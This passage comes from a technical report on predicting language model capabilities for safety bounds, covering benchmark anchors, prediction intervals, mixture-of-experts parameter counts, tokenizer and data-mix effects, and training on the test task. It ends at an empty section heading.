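A single anchor looks more useful in the table than in the BenchPress results. Predictions from one random score had a median error of 9.2 points on new models. Guessing each benchmark's average gave an error of about 10 points in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's main test, though the error would probably be larger for new models, which tend to be stronger than the average older model. A single random benchmark may be a poor guide to the rest, so the developer's choice of benchmarks matters.

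### Picking the anchors

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) compares ways of choosing anchor benchmarks. An anchor that has a correlation of ρ with the target benchmark leaves 1 − ρ² of the target's variance unexplained. A correlation of 0.97 reduces the standard deviation to 24% of its original value, but 0.62 only reduces it to 78%.

A second anchor adds little if it duplicates the first. Suppose two anchors each have a correlation of 0.7 with the target. One alone explains 49% of the variance. Together they explain 50% if their correlation with each other is 0.95, and 75% if it is 0.3. Smola also found that one shouldn't simply pick the benchmarks that the existing selection predicts worst. This favours outliers, which are of no use for predicting other benchmarks. The methods that worked best picked benchmarks that predict others well. These methods are designed to predict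 all benchmarks well on average, but a developer who has to bound a model's capability at one dangerous task should look for benchmarks that correlate with that task.

An anchor also needs a suitable difficulty. The forum post *a benchmark is a sensor* describes each benchmark by its slope, difficulty and noise, which together determine how precisely a score measures a model's general capability. Noise of three percentage points is about 0.12 on the logit scale when the score is near 50%, but about 0.63 when it is near 95%. A strong new model's score on a nearly solved benchmark is therefore almost useless as an anchor.

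Relying on very few scores is risky. Epoch AI leaves models with fewer than four benchmark scores out of its capabilities index because the estimates would be too uncertain. It also uses each model's highest score across settings such as the amount of reasoning, which is the right choice for an upper bound. BenchPress instead keeps one standard setting per model, usually the one its developer features.

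### When the prediction is less reliable

Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed parts of their data to find out what BenchPress depends on. Predictions got worse without models whose scores closely track the new model's, and when fewer of the new model's own scores were known. With three scores revealed, the newest third of the models was harder to predict from the oldest third than from the middle third. Error also increased when a benchmark had few known scores or no other benchmark correlated closely with it.

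Removing other models from the same company, however, made no clear difference, and neither did model size. A release from an unknown company is therefore no harder to predict if its strengths and weaknesses are familiar. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos say BenchPress cannot reliably predict a model with an unusual profile. A new architecture or data mix might produce such a profile, but they did not test either as a factor. DeepSeek-R1, the earliest of the 27 models, had the second-largest error when predicted from five scores. Only 23 older models were available for predicting it, and few of them were reasoning models.

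Prediction is also harder for models stronger than those in the fit. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* tested 11 methods that predict a model's score on a whole benchmark from a small part of its questions. All of them relied on similarity between models. Their accuracy dropped markedly for these stronger models, and few beat a simple baseline. Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise concede that the scaling equations of Ruan and colleagues suit this situation better than BenchPress does. BenchPress includes 47 closed models, so an open release often has stronger models to serve as neighbours, but the first model to reach a new level has none.

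### From a typical error to a bound

A median error of 4.8 points is too small to serve as a margin. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also calculate 90% intervals, which are about 27 points wide. The upper end is therefore about 13.5 points above the prediction, and if errors are as common in one direction as in the other, 5% of true scores exceed it. This distance is almost three times the median error of 4.6 points in the same test. If errors were normally distributed, it would be 2.4 times the median error, so large misses are more common than they would be under a normal distribution with the same median error.

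For a predicted score of 50%, the bound would be 63.5%, a margin of 0.55 on the logit scale. This is close to the 0.54 for five anchors in the table above. It is also about half the rough margin of 1.0 for a prediction from compute alone, so anchors are clearly worth having, though the margin is still not small.

The coverage of these intervals is less certain than their width. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their 80% intervals had between 79.8% and 80.0% coverage on the 23 benchmarks with the most data. But they tested this by hiding scores from models already in the table, which is easier than predicting a new release. The intervals were also much wider on benchmarks with less data. The typical 80% interval was 23 points wide with 20 other models' scores on the benchmark, and 32 points wide with five. Few models have public results on dangerous tasks, so the wider interval is more realistic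 for those tasks.

Hu and colleagues report that for unseen runs, including those from new families, the interval between their 10% and 90% levels contained 77.6% of the true accuracies, close to the expected 80%. This figure combines errors in both directions and all the test conditions. A developer would want to know how many accuracies from new families were above the upper level.

### Scores that somebody chose to publish

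Most scores in BenchPress come from developers' publications, which report results for the companies' own models and for competitors'. Using different testing software can change a score by more than five points, and repeated runs of the same test can differ by one to three points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos add that companies' figures for their own models may be too high.

Inflated anchors do less harm to a safety bound than anchors that are too low, because they raise the prediction. But a developer that uses anchors to justify a release benefits from a low bound, and could get one by choosing tests on which its model happens to do badly. Fixing the list of anchors and the test settings before anyone runs the model would remove most of this freedom to choose. An outside evaluator could also pick the list.

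### Dangerous tasks and their neighbours

The median correlation between a benchmark in BenchPress and its best neighbour is 0.97, which suggests that most benchmarks have a close match. But some of these correlations come from only five models scored on both benchmarks, all among the most capable of their time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that with so few and such similar models, almost any two benchmarks will correlate. Smola judged an earlier version of the data, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, too sparse to estimate the correlations well.

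A safety suite has the weakest best neighbour of any benchmark, at 0.62. Such suites usually test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the figure isn't direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but it shows that some of the relevant benchmarks don't closely track the rest. CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, is a more useful example. On the second factor it is near competition mathematics and search tasks, at the opposite end from several coding benchmarks. Using only coding scores as anchors for CyberGym could therefore mislead a developer about the new model, even though coding seems a natural choice.

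A developer that can test its model on the dangerous task itself doesn't need to infer the score from other benchmarks. That test doesn't measure what the model could do after further training, but the developer can also fine-tune the model before release and test it again.

Predicting performance on the dangerous task from smaller models in the family is harder, because they may all score zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving models part of a worked solution. Accuracy rises smoothly with more help, even for models that fail every problem without it. The researchers fit one curve relating accuracy to both model size and amount of help, then use it to predict a larger model's accuracy with no help. Across several families and three benchmarks, this reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

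The largest test used GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and a stronger model helped the small models by influencing their choice of words. The forecast for a model trained with 10²³ operations, based on models trained with at most 10²⁰, was within three points of its true score of 25.9%. An ordinary scaling curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, an error of about half the true score. Underestimates like this can put a model's true score above its predicted upper bound. The simpler versions of the method need a correct worked solution to every problem in the benchmark, and for a dangerous task those solutions would themselves need protection.

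## From dense to mixture-of-experts models

A developer who wants to bound the capabilities of a mixture-of-experts model using results from dense models first has to decide which parameter count to use. The model stores many more parameters than are active on each token, but a scaling law fitted to dense models takes only one count. The count that gives the right prediction seems to depend on the task. It is close to the total for recalling facts and closer to the active count for mathematical reasoning.

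### Routing and the two parameter counts

Each layer of an ordinary language model has an attention part, which lets tokens draw on one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has multiple feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a gating function, usually called the router, that chooses among them. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The router scores every expert for the current token, turns the scores into probabilities, and keeps the few experts with the highest probabilities. If the layer uses two experts and the top two have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, it rescales these to 0.67 and 0.33 and uses them as weights when adding the two experts' outputs.

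Experts can be smaller than the block they replace. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) defines granularity as the width of an expert divided by the width of the ordinary block. If a layer has 64 experts with a granularity of one quarter and uses four per token, it does as much feed-forward computation as a dense layer but stores 16 times as many feed-forward parameters.

The ratio for the whole model is lower, because the experts multiply neither the attention part nor the vocabulary table. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, count the parameters of a simple design, with full-sized experts and one expert per token, as

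active = 2 × width × vocabulary + 13 × layers × width²

total = 2 × width × vocabulary + (4 + 9 × experts) × layers × width²

The 4 stands for attention and each 9 for one expert. A model with a width of 1,024, 16 layers, 32 experts and a vocabulary of 50,257 has 321 million active parameters and 5.0 billion in total. It has 32 times as many experts as a dense model but only about 16 times as many parameters.

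### One release, three predictions

Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 300 billion parameters, uses 30 billion per token, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. The developer can base a prediction only on dense models, which follow the line of family A from the earlier example, with a score of 0.64 at 10²⁴ operations and a gain of 1.0 on the logit scale per tenfold increase in compute. For the model's effective size, the developer could use the active parameter count, the total count, or, by an informal rule, the square root of their product.

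| Size entered | Parameters | 6 × parameters × tokens | Logit | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 30 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Square root | 95 billion | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| Total | 300 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.85 | 0.86 |

The predictions from the active and total parameter counts differ by 16 percentage points, or 1.0 on the logit scale. A poor choice of count could therefore cause an error as large as the rough margin for an untested family. In general, the difference on the logit scale is the family slope times log₁₀(total / active).

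Even the active count doesn't fully determine the compute. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that 6 × active parameters × tokens leaves out the operations in which attention compares tokens with each other, since these involve no parameters. The designs in the paper's main grid needed between 7 and 17 operations per active parameter and token rather than 6. For family A, the correction is between 0.07 and 0.45 on the logit scale. A developer can avoid this error by counting the operations exactly.

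*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for using the active parameter count. It proves that the error of mixture-of-experts models falls with active parameters at the same rate as it does for dense models, apart from an added term for routing. But this is a worst-case limit on error, so it guarantees only a minimum level of performance. A safety bound needs a maximum, which the proof does not provide.

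Predicting a mixture-of-experts model's performance from its total parameter count can give too high an estimate. Brogueira and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with one billion parameters, 302 million of them active, and a dense model with about one billion parameters, all active. After training on 10 billion tokens, the dense model had a loss of 3.10 and an average accuracy of 45.0%, while the mixture-of-experts model had a loss of 3.23 and an average accuracy of 42.8%.

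### Laws that include the experts

Ludziejewski and colleagues trained more than 280 dense and mixture-of-experts models and fitted one law to all of them:

loss = a × X^δ × active^(α + γ ln X) + b × X^ω × tokens^(β + ζ ln X) + c

X is an adjusted number of experts. It is 2.07 for a dense model and can never exceed 290, which allows for diminishing returns from very many experts. For any fixed number of experts, the law reduces to the standard form with one term for size and one for data. These are the fitted values:

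| Experts | Size constant | Size exponent | Data constant | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 30.4 | 0.182 | 54.0 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 24.8 | 0.173 | 87.7 | 0.219 |
| 16 | 19.0 | 0.162 | 167.5 | 0.249 |
| 32 | 16.5 | 0.156 | 234.7 | 0.265 |

All four values differ from the dense case. Only the irreducible loss, c, stays at 1.364, because the researchers assume that it depends on the text alone. The data exponent changes more than the parameter exponent. With 32 experts, it is about a third higher than in a dense model, so these models gain more from additional text. They gain slightly less from additional active parameters. The gap between dense and sparse models therefore changes with both size and data, so a developer can't correct a dense law with a constant offset.

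We can also use the law to calculate which dense model would reach the same loss on the same number of tokens. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained the designs in the first two rows below. The third row is the example release, for which 16 experts give roughly the right ratio of total to active parameters.

| Active | Total | Tokens | Square-root size | Dense model with equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
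| 1.1 billion | 3.0 billion | 80 billion | 1.8 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 0.32 billion | 5.0 billion | 16 billion | 1.3 billion | 0.9 billion |
| 30 billion | 300 billion | 10 trillion | 95 billion | 64 billion |

In all three cases, the equivalent dense model has more parameters than the active count but fewer than the square-root rule gives. The effective size is active × (total / active)^w, where w is 0 for the active count, 0.5 for the square-root rule and 1 for the total count. In the three rows, w is 0.38, 0.39 and 0.33. If the example release had been trained on only 600 billion tokens, w would be 0.43, so no single value is right for every training run. With a w of 0.33, family A's line predicts a score of 0.76.

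The law is accurate within its range. On the 30 runs with the lowest losses, which the researchers left out of the fit, the typical error was 0.004 and the largest was 0.018. But those models had at most 2.7 billion active parameters, 32 experts and 80 billion training tokens. The example release has 11 times as many active parameters and was trained on 125 times as many tokens. Ludziejewski and colleagues also expect smaller experts, which current models use, to be more efficient than the full-sized ones they studied, so the estimate of 64 billion may be too low.

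A later law has more variables. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, ran 446 experiments and arrived at

loss = (eG + f/G + mS² + nS) × (1/total^α + k/active^α + h × active/total) + a/total^α + b/tokens^β + c/active^α + ε

G is the number of experts used per token, and S is the fraction of those that are shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. The size exponent α is 0.238, the data exponent β is 0.469 and the irreducible loss ε is 1.818. Total and active parameters each have their own term, with similar constants (a is 38.1 and c is 31.1).

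Zhao and colleagues fitted the law to models with 133 million to 3.4 billion total parameters, trained on 10 to 50 billion tokens. They then checked it on models with up to 9 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Its average error was 0.006, compared with 0.015 and 0.018 for two older laws that they refitted to the same data.

Both laws fit their own data to within about 0.01, but they give opposite predictions about whether doubling the active or the total parameters of the example release would lower its loss more. Under the joint law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, doubling the active parameters would lower the loss by about 0.030 and doubling the total parameters by 0.010. Under the law of Zhao and colleagues, with nine experts per token and one of them shared, the reductions are 0.006 and 0.016. Part of the reason is that the second law holds the number of experts per token fixed,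 so more active parameters mean fewer and larger experts. The training data also differ.

The studies also disagree about design details. Zhao and colleagues call shared experts essential, while Li and colleagues found in more than 2,000 runs that adding a shared expert gave equal or worse results. Li and colleagues also found, in models with 10 to 300 million active parameters, that loss kept falling as they added experts, even when the experts held 128 times as many parameters as a token used. At 10 and 20 million, mixture-of-experts models did no better than dense ones unless they trained for longer, so small pilot models can fail to show the advantage of a larger release.

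### Equal loss, unequal reasoning

All these laws predict loss. A developer can measure the loss of a finished model, so the remaining problem would be small if sparse and dense models with the same loss had the same abilities. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found that they do for some tasks but not for mathematics.

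Nakamura and colleagues trained a grid of 16-layer models with the same basic design as Mixtral. The models had widths of 512, 1,024 or 2,048, between 8 and 256 experts per layer, and 2, 4, 8 or 16 experts per token, with fewer combinations at the largest width. They trained every model on the same 125 billion tokens: 43 billion of web text, 32 billion of mathematics, 49 billion of scientific papers, books and reference works, and 1 billion of code. They then tested the models on TriviaQA (factual questions), HellaSwag, and two sets of school mathematics problems, GSM8K and its variant GSM-Plus.

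Adding experts while holding the width and the number of experts per token fixed steadily lowered the training loss. On TriviaQA and HellaSwag, the task loss also fell and accuracy rose. On GSM8K and GSM-Plus, the task loss fell at first, then rose even as the training loss kept falling. Accuracy on GSM8K stopped improving and in some cases got worse. A forecaster who extrapolated from the early trend on these two benchmarks would have overestimated the sparsest models' ability.

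Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token solved more of the mathematics problems, whereas errors on TriviaQA and HellaSwag depended on the loss and hardly at all on sparsity. Sparser models did better on all four tests when few parameters were active, but denser models overtook them on mathematics as the number of active parameters grew. Nakamura and colleagues saw the same change on two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, after training on a corpus of mostly Python code.

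They suggest two causes. Reasoning may need a lot of computation per token, which adding idle experts doesn't increase. It also seems to need enough training text per total parameter, since accuracy on the mathematics tests peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter. With 125 billion tokens, that ratio gives a model of about six billion parameters, so the larger models in the grid had too little data.

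The second cause may matter less for current releases. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on about 21 tokens per total parameter, and the example release on 33. Nakamura and colleagues accept that with more text, the best design for reasoning could be sparser. They trained one model on a trillion tokens, which raised its TriviaQA score from 28% to 54% and its GSM8K score from 32% to 36%. But that model had only 16 experts, so we can't tell from it whether more text would remove the disadvantage of very sparse models.

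For models with open weights, it matters whether further training closes the gap. Nakamura and colleagues trained their models on GSM8K's practice problems with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers that are better than the model's other attempts at the same problem. Scores improved, but beyond a certain point the models with lower pretraining loss still did worse. The same pattern appeared when they trained on a different set of mathematics problems, and when they let each model answer 128 times and took the most common answer.

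A further test makes this result less certain. The pretraining text included GSM8K's practice problems and synthetic problems based on them. When the researchers removed these problems and trained again, the pattern before reinforcement learning stayed the same, but some of the trends after it changed. They left the reason to future work. The gap's persistence after fine-tuning may therefore depend on what the models had already seen. Also, 105 steps of reinforcement learning is little compared with what people could do with published weights.

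With the number of experts fixed at 16, lower learning rates and smaller initial parameter values also led to better reasoning at the same training loss. A comparison between two developers' models would mix these effects with the effect of sparsity.

### Why facts and reasoning might differ

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason for the difference. A single-layer model needs a certain width to decide whether a path of exactly two steps connects two points in a network, and adding experts cannot make up for a smaller width. A sparse model with K experts is narrower by a factor of √K than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. Once K exceeds roughly the square of the logarithm of the input length, the sparse model is too narrow for the task, while the dense model can still solve it.

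Memorising is different because each expert can store its own part of the data. To memorise labels for n random sequences, a dense model needs about n parameters, while a mixture-of-experts model needs about √(n × m) active parameters, where m is the size of the vector that represents each token. For a million sequences and an m of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the dense model needs one million parameters and the mixture-of-experts model needs 32,000 active ones.

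These proofs concern one layer, and real models have dozens, but the experimental results are consistent with them. In a shortest-path task, adding experts didn't improve accuracy, while widening a dense model did. In a phone-book memorisation task, mixture-of-experts models matched dense models with the same total number of parameters. Jelassi and colleagues also trained models on 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or of mathematics. The mixture-of-experts models, with far fewer active parameters, came close to dense models of equal total size on questions about world knowledge, but did worse than them on common-sense and mathematics tests.

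So w is close to 1 for factual recall and well below 1 for reasoning. It isn't always obvious which of the two a benchmark tests. Jelassi and colleagues group HellaSwag with common-sense reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues group it with memorisation. Their results are compatible, because a sparse model can improve on HellaSwag with every added expert and still do worse than a dense model that uses all its parameters on every token.

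### Reconciling this with Llama and Mamba

The choice of tasks is the best-supported explanation for why the two studies differ on how much architecture matters. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that Llama and Mamba models with equal general loss have nearly the same task losses, which seems to suggest that architecture hardly matters. But they used multiple-choice tests and had nothing like GSM8K, where a model has to write out a solution in several steps. Both studies included HellaSwag and found that performance on it follows loss regardless of architecture.

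Scale could also explain it, because the models Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves were small. In Nakamura and colleagues' grid, denser models were better at mathematics only when many parameters were active, so a comparison of small models could easily miss the effect.

The third possibility is that moving to Mamba and moving to mixture-of-experts are different kinds of change. Mamba changes how information moves between tokens, but like Llama it uses all its parameters on each one. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, so they can store more without computing more. If this is the reason, the Llama and Mamba result should carry over to other dense designs at larger scale, but not to sparse ones. Nobody has yet trained dense, Mamba and mixture-of-experts models on the same text and compared them on multi-step problems, so all three explanations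 remain open.

### Which error breaks a bound

Whether a prediction is too low to serve as a safe bound depends on the task, the quantity used to make the prediction, and the kind of model the developer had data for.

| Prediction | Recalling facts | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Dense law, active count | Much too low | Probably somewhat too low |
| Dense law, total count | About right | Too high |
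| Dense law, release's own loss | About right | Probably too high |
| Law from sparser models, release's own loss | About right | Too low |

The greatest danger is in the first row, for tasks that depend on obscure facts. A developer who enters the active count of the example release could predict too low by the full 1.0 on the logit scale. For reasoning, the joint law suggests an error of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the true error may be smaller, since sparse models seem to reason no better than dense ones at equal loss. A dangerous task may need both abilities. For example, attacking a computer system requires knowing its particular flaws and planning a series of steps. Without a test that separates the two abilities, the total count is the safer choice.

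The last row matters because most large open models are now sparse, so a forecaster's data may soon contain few dense ones. A new dense model, or one that uses more experts per token, may then reason better than the older models did at the same loss, which would make the bound too low.

High sparsity is also a weak reason for a developer to lower the bound on a reasoning task if the model's weights are open. If the model is weak because it had too little training text per parameter, other people can train it on more. Switching on more experts without retraining is less of a concern. When Nakamura and colleagues did this with a finished model, it sometimes improved results on a single attempt but gave no gain when the model could answer many times. In the experiments of Brogueira and colleagues, going from two experts to eight raised the loss of a standard model by 0.58. Neither study retrained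 the model with more experts switched on, which someone with the weights could do.

### An experiment to measure the correction

A matched experiment could measure w directly. One suitable design would train a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active and 30 billion total parameters, and dense models with 3, 9.5 and 30 billion parameters. All four would use the same tokenizer, data mix and recipe, and each would train on 600 billion tokens, or 20 per total parameter of the sparse model. By the usual formula, the four runs would take about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, less than 2% of the training compute of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. Training a second sparse model with the same total size but more experts per token would show whether reasoning at equal loss depends on the number of experts used.

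The researchers would then fine-tune every model on the same material and test it before and after on factual questions, on multi-step problems, and on a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. The position of the sparse model between the dense ones gives w for each task, and the correction to a prediction that uses the active count is

w × family slope × log₁₀(total / active)

The comparison should use the best available fine-tuning method for each kind of model. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports that its method improved the average mathematics accuracy of four mixture-of-experts models by 1.0 to 3.3 points over earlier methods. Near a score of 50%, 3.3 points is 0.13 on the logit scale, or about a third of the correction for reasoning in the example. An older method would make mixture-of-experts models look weaker than they are,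 and a bound based on the experiment would be too low.

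## Changes of tokenizer and data mix

Every model in the experiment above has the same tokenizer and data mix, but real releases often change both. A new tokenizer mostly causes accounting errors, which a developer can correct, but it also changes how well a model does arithmetic and handles languages with little training text. A new data mix is harder to allow for because it can raise or lower a single skill without changing general scores, and outsiders seldom know what is in it.

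### Two tokenizers on one text

To get bits per byte, the measure that makes losses comparable between tokenizers, one divides the loss per token by the average number of bytes in a token and by ln 2, or 0.693:

bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × bytes per token)

Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, compared several tokenizers at equal compute, with the best model size for each. Ordinary byte pair encoding (BPE) builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces of text that often occur together. The researchers also disabled 90% of that vocabulary, split text into single characters, and tried SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words. These are the best results with 2 × 10²¹ operations, worked out for a text of a million bytes:

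| Tokenizer | Bytes per token | Tokens | Loss per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1.01 | 990,000 | 0.63 | 0.903 |
| BPE, 90% disabled | 3.71 | 270,000 | 2.18 | 0.847 |
| BPE | 4.57 | 219,000 | 2.69 | 0.848 |
| SuperBPE | 6.16 | 162,000 | 3.66 | 0.858 |

The losses per token follow from the other columns if the text splits into tokens the way the training text did. The character-level model has by far the lowest loss per token but the worst bits per byte of the four. Its losses add up to about 626,000 over 990,000 tokens, while the BPE model's add up to 588,000 over fewer tokens. Ordinary BPE reached the character-level model's 0.903 bits per byte with about a sixth of the compute.

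Bits per byte can also mislead. Models with different tokenizers see different amounts of text in 2,048 tokens, so Limisiewicz and colleagues gave every model the same 8,192 bytes. The measure can't compare languages either. When they padded English with meaningless bytes to twice its length, the best result fell from 0.960 to 0.492 bits per byte, although the text contained no less information. Hindi, whose script needs more bytes per character, scored 0.337. A developer can therefore lower a model's average by testing it on more Hindi.

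### Token counts, compute and parameters

The number of bytes per token also enters the compute estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × bytes of text / bytes per token

Suppose a developer discloses only that it trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 45 trillion bytes of English. With the tokenizers in the table, excluding the character-level one, the training compute could range from 1.3 × 10²⁴ to 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. For family A from the earlier example, that is a difference of 0.22 on the logit scale.

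Conversely, equal token counts can represent unequal amounts of text. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, each on about 100 billion tokens. That was about 100 gigabytes of text for the tokenizer that splits text into bytes and 471 gigabytes for Gemma-2's.

The first table suggests that a forecaster should not give a model credit for the extra text. At equal compute, the SuperBPE model did slightly worse than the BPE model. BPE would have reached the same result with about two thirds of the compute, a difference of 0.17 for family A. Compute is therefore a reasonable basis for comparing English models with different tokenizers, and the remaining error is modest. A law with a separate term for training tokens does need a correction, because the amount of text per token varies. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the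 best amount of English training text is about 60 bytes per parameter, whatever the tokenizer. That is 13 tokens per parameter with ordinary BPE and about 60 with characters, so it makes sense to measure the data term in bytes.

The vocabulary also affects the parameter count. Each entry needs a vector of the model's width, usually one for input and another for output. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) describes models with 1.27 billion parameters, of which only 682 million are in the layers. The rest are in three tables of 197 million each, with one row per vocabulary entry. Two of the tables are used only to look up rows, which takes almost no arithmetic, so only the 879 million parameters in the layers and the output table count towards the training budget. Using the full 1.27 billion would overstate the compute by 45%.

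This error mostly disappears in large models. At a width of 8,192, an input table for the same vocabulary has about 1.05 billion parameters, or 1.5% of a 70-billion-parameter model. But a developer who uses a small model as an anchor and counts all parameters in both models will underestimate the increase in compute between them. For family A, the prediction for the large model would be about 0.15 too low.

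### Numbers, code and languages

The general effect of tokenizer choice seems small if the tokenizer is sensible. Meister trained models with 46 tokenizers, and apart from one control, they scored between about 0.71 and 0.74 bits per byte on held-out text. At a similar scale, Limisiewicz and colleagues improved by 0.03 bits per byte when they doubled compute. So the whole range is equivalent to at most about one doubling of compute, or 0.3 for family A.

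Arithmetic is an exception. Some tokenizers group digits from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. To add 678, the model then has to combine a token that counts hundreds with one that counts ones. Grouping from the right gives 12 and 345, and the 345 lines up with the 678. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that Qwen models use a token for each digit, while newer Llama models have tokens for numbers of up to three digits. It cites experiments in which single digits, or grouping from the right, gave better arithmetic. Meister cites a difference of about 20% in accuracy from the choice of splitting alone. If that means 20 percentage points near 50% accuracy, it is 0.8 on the logit scale, almost as much as the rough margin for an untested family.

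Small experiments support this. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) compares four-layer models that learn to add three-digit numbers, some with one token per digit and some with one token per number. Tokenization affected performance mainly through how the model had to write its answer, and less through how it read the question. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a model with three-digit tokens learned six-digit addition with a structure from which researchers could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10, while a model with one token for most six-digit numbers learned no such structure. Fine-tuning a model to write numbers digit by digit would probably remove some of the handicap from its tokenizer, so a bound shouldn't rely on that handicap.

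For code, the tokenizer's effect depends on the data mix, so a tokenizer offset measured with one mix may not hold with another. Meister trained a second set of models on half mathematics and half code. Models whose tokens lined up with units of code tended to do better on the programming test MBPP, with a correlation of 0.61, which she attributes to how the vocabulary handles line breaks. But the tokenizers that predicted code best in the general models were not reliably the best in the second set. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.72.

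*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) trained 123 models with 54 tokenizers and measured bits per byte in 31 languages. The rarer a language was in the training data, the more its results varied between tokenizers. Leaving a language out of the text used to build the tokenizer made results worse in every language, but giving rare languages a larger share of that text also made their results worse. The extra tokens may have been too rare in training for the models to learn them well. Sixteen tokenizers each gave the best result in at least one language, so a bound on a model's capabilities in one language, such as Bengali, needs an anchor in that language.

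Forecasters would benefit from being able to predict these effects from the tokenizer alone. Using nine measures that require no model training, Meister and colleagues correctly predicted which of two tokenizers would give lower bits per byte in 89% of cases. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, studied 159 models in nine languages and found no measure that consistently predicted benchmark scores. These results are compatible because Meister and colleagues predicted loss with the training data and architecture held fixed, while Lopardo, Salim and colleagues tried to predict task scores across model families, as the developer of a new family would have to.

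A developer also cannot count on size to make up for a poor tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues changed the notation or formatting of easy questions and measured how much accuracy fell. With scientific notation, the drop ranged from 10% to 43% depending on the tokenizer, though this result is based on only 44 original questions. Across all the changes, three models with the same tokenizer and 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters had average drops of 26%, 26% and 22%.

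### How one skill can move alone

General scores and the loss both average over many subjects. Suppose one developer devotes 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token mix to laboratory biology and another devotes 1%. The second model is trained on 100 billion tokens about the subject instead of 10 billion, while the rest of its data shrinks by less than 1%. If scores on the subject rose with the amount of text about it as family A's scores rise with compute, the second model would score 1.0 higher on the logit scale, or 64% instead of 40%. On a general test with 2% of its questions on laboratory biology, this would raise the overall score by about half a point, which is less than the change that retraining the same model can cause.

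Real models show similar gaps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1, scored 89.3% and 89.0% on MMLU-Pro. On CVE-Bench, a hacking test, they scored 50.5% and 36.7%, a difference of 0.57 on the logit scale, while both scored 40.0% on Cybench, another hacking test. The models differ in more than their data, so the CVE-Bench gap doesn't measure the effect of the data mix, but it shows how poorly a general score can predict a particular hacking skill.

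### Training on the test task

Data mixes can differ in how well they prepare a model for benchmarks. Developers increasingly include instructions, questions and answers in pretraining, or choose the mix that scores best on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. It is legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves, but it makes models harder to compare.

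They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K. To separate the effect of compute from the effect of age, they fitted

accuracy = chance level + a × max(0, log compute − threshold) + θ × newer

where "newer" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest. They chose that date because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then. The number θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute.

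They then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. This took little compute compared with pretraining.

| Advantage of newer models | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

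About 93% of the gap on MMLU and 97% of the gap on GSM8K disappeared, and what remained was not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning than newer ones, and some that had scored at chance made double-digit gains.

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. They fine-tuned only a copy of each older model, which created gaps of 8.6 and 22.3 points over the originals. When they fine-tuned both groups, the gaps shrank to 0.6 points.

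The newer models' lead depended on the question format, which counts against leaked questions as an alternative explanation. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers scored each answer by the probability the model gave it as a continuation. When the researchers listed the answers to the same questions as options A to D, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. The newer models were therefore mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions. They also lost their lead on MMLU when the options were no longer listed.

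### What this means for fine-tuned capability

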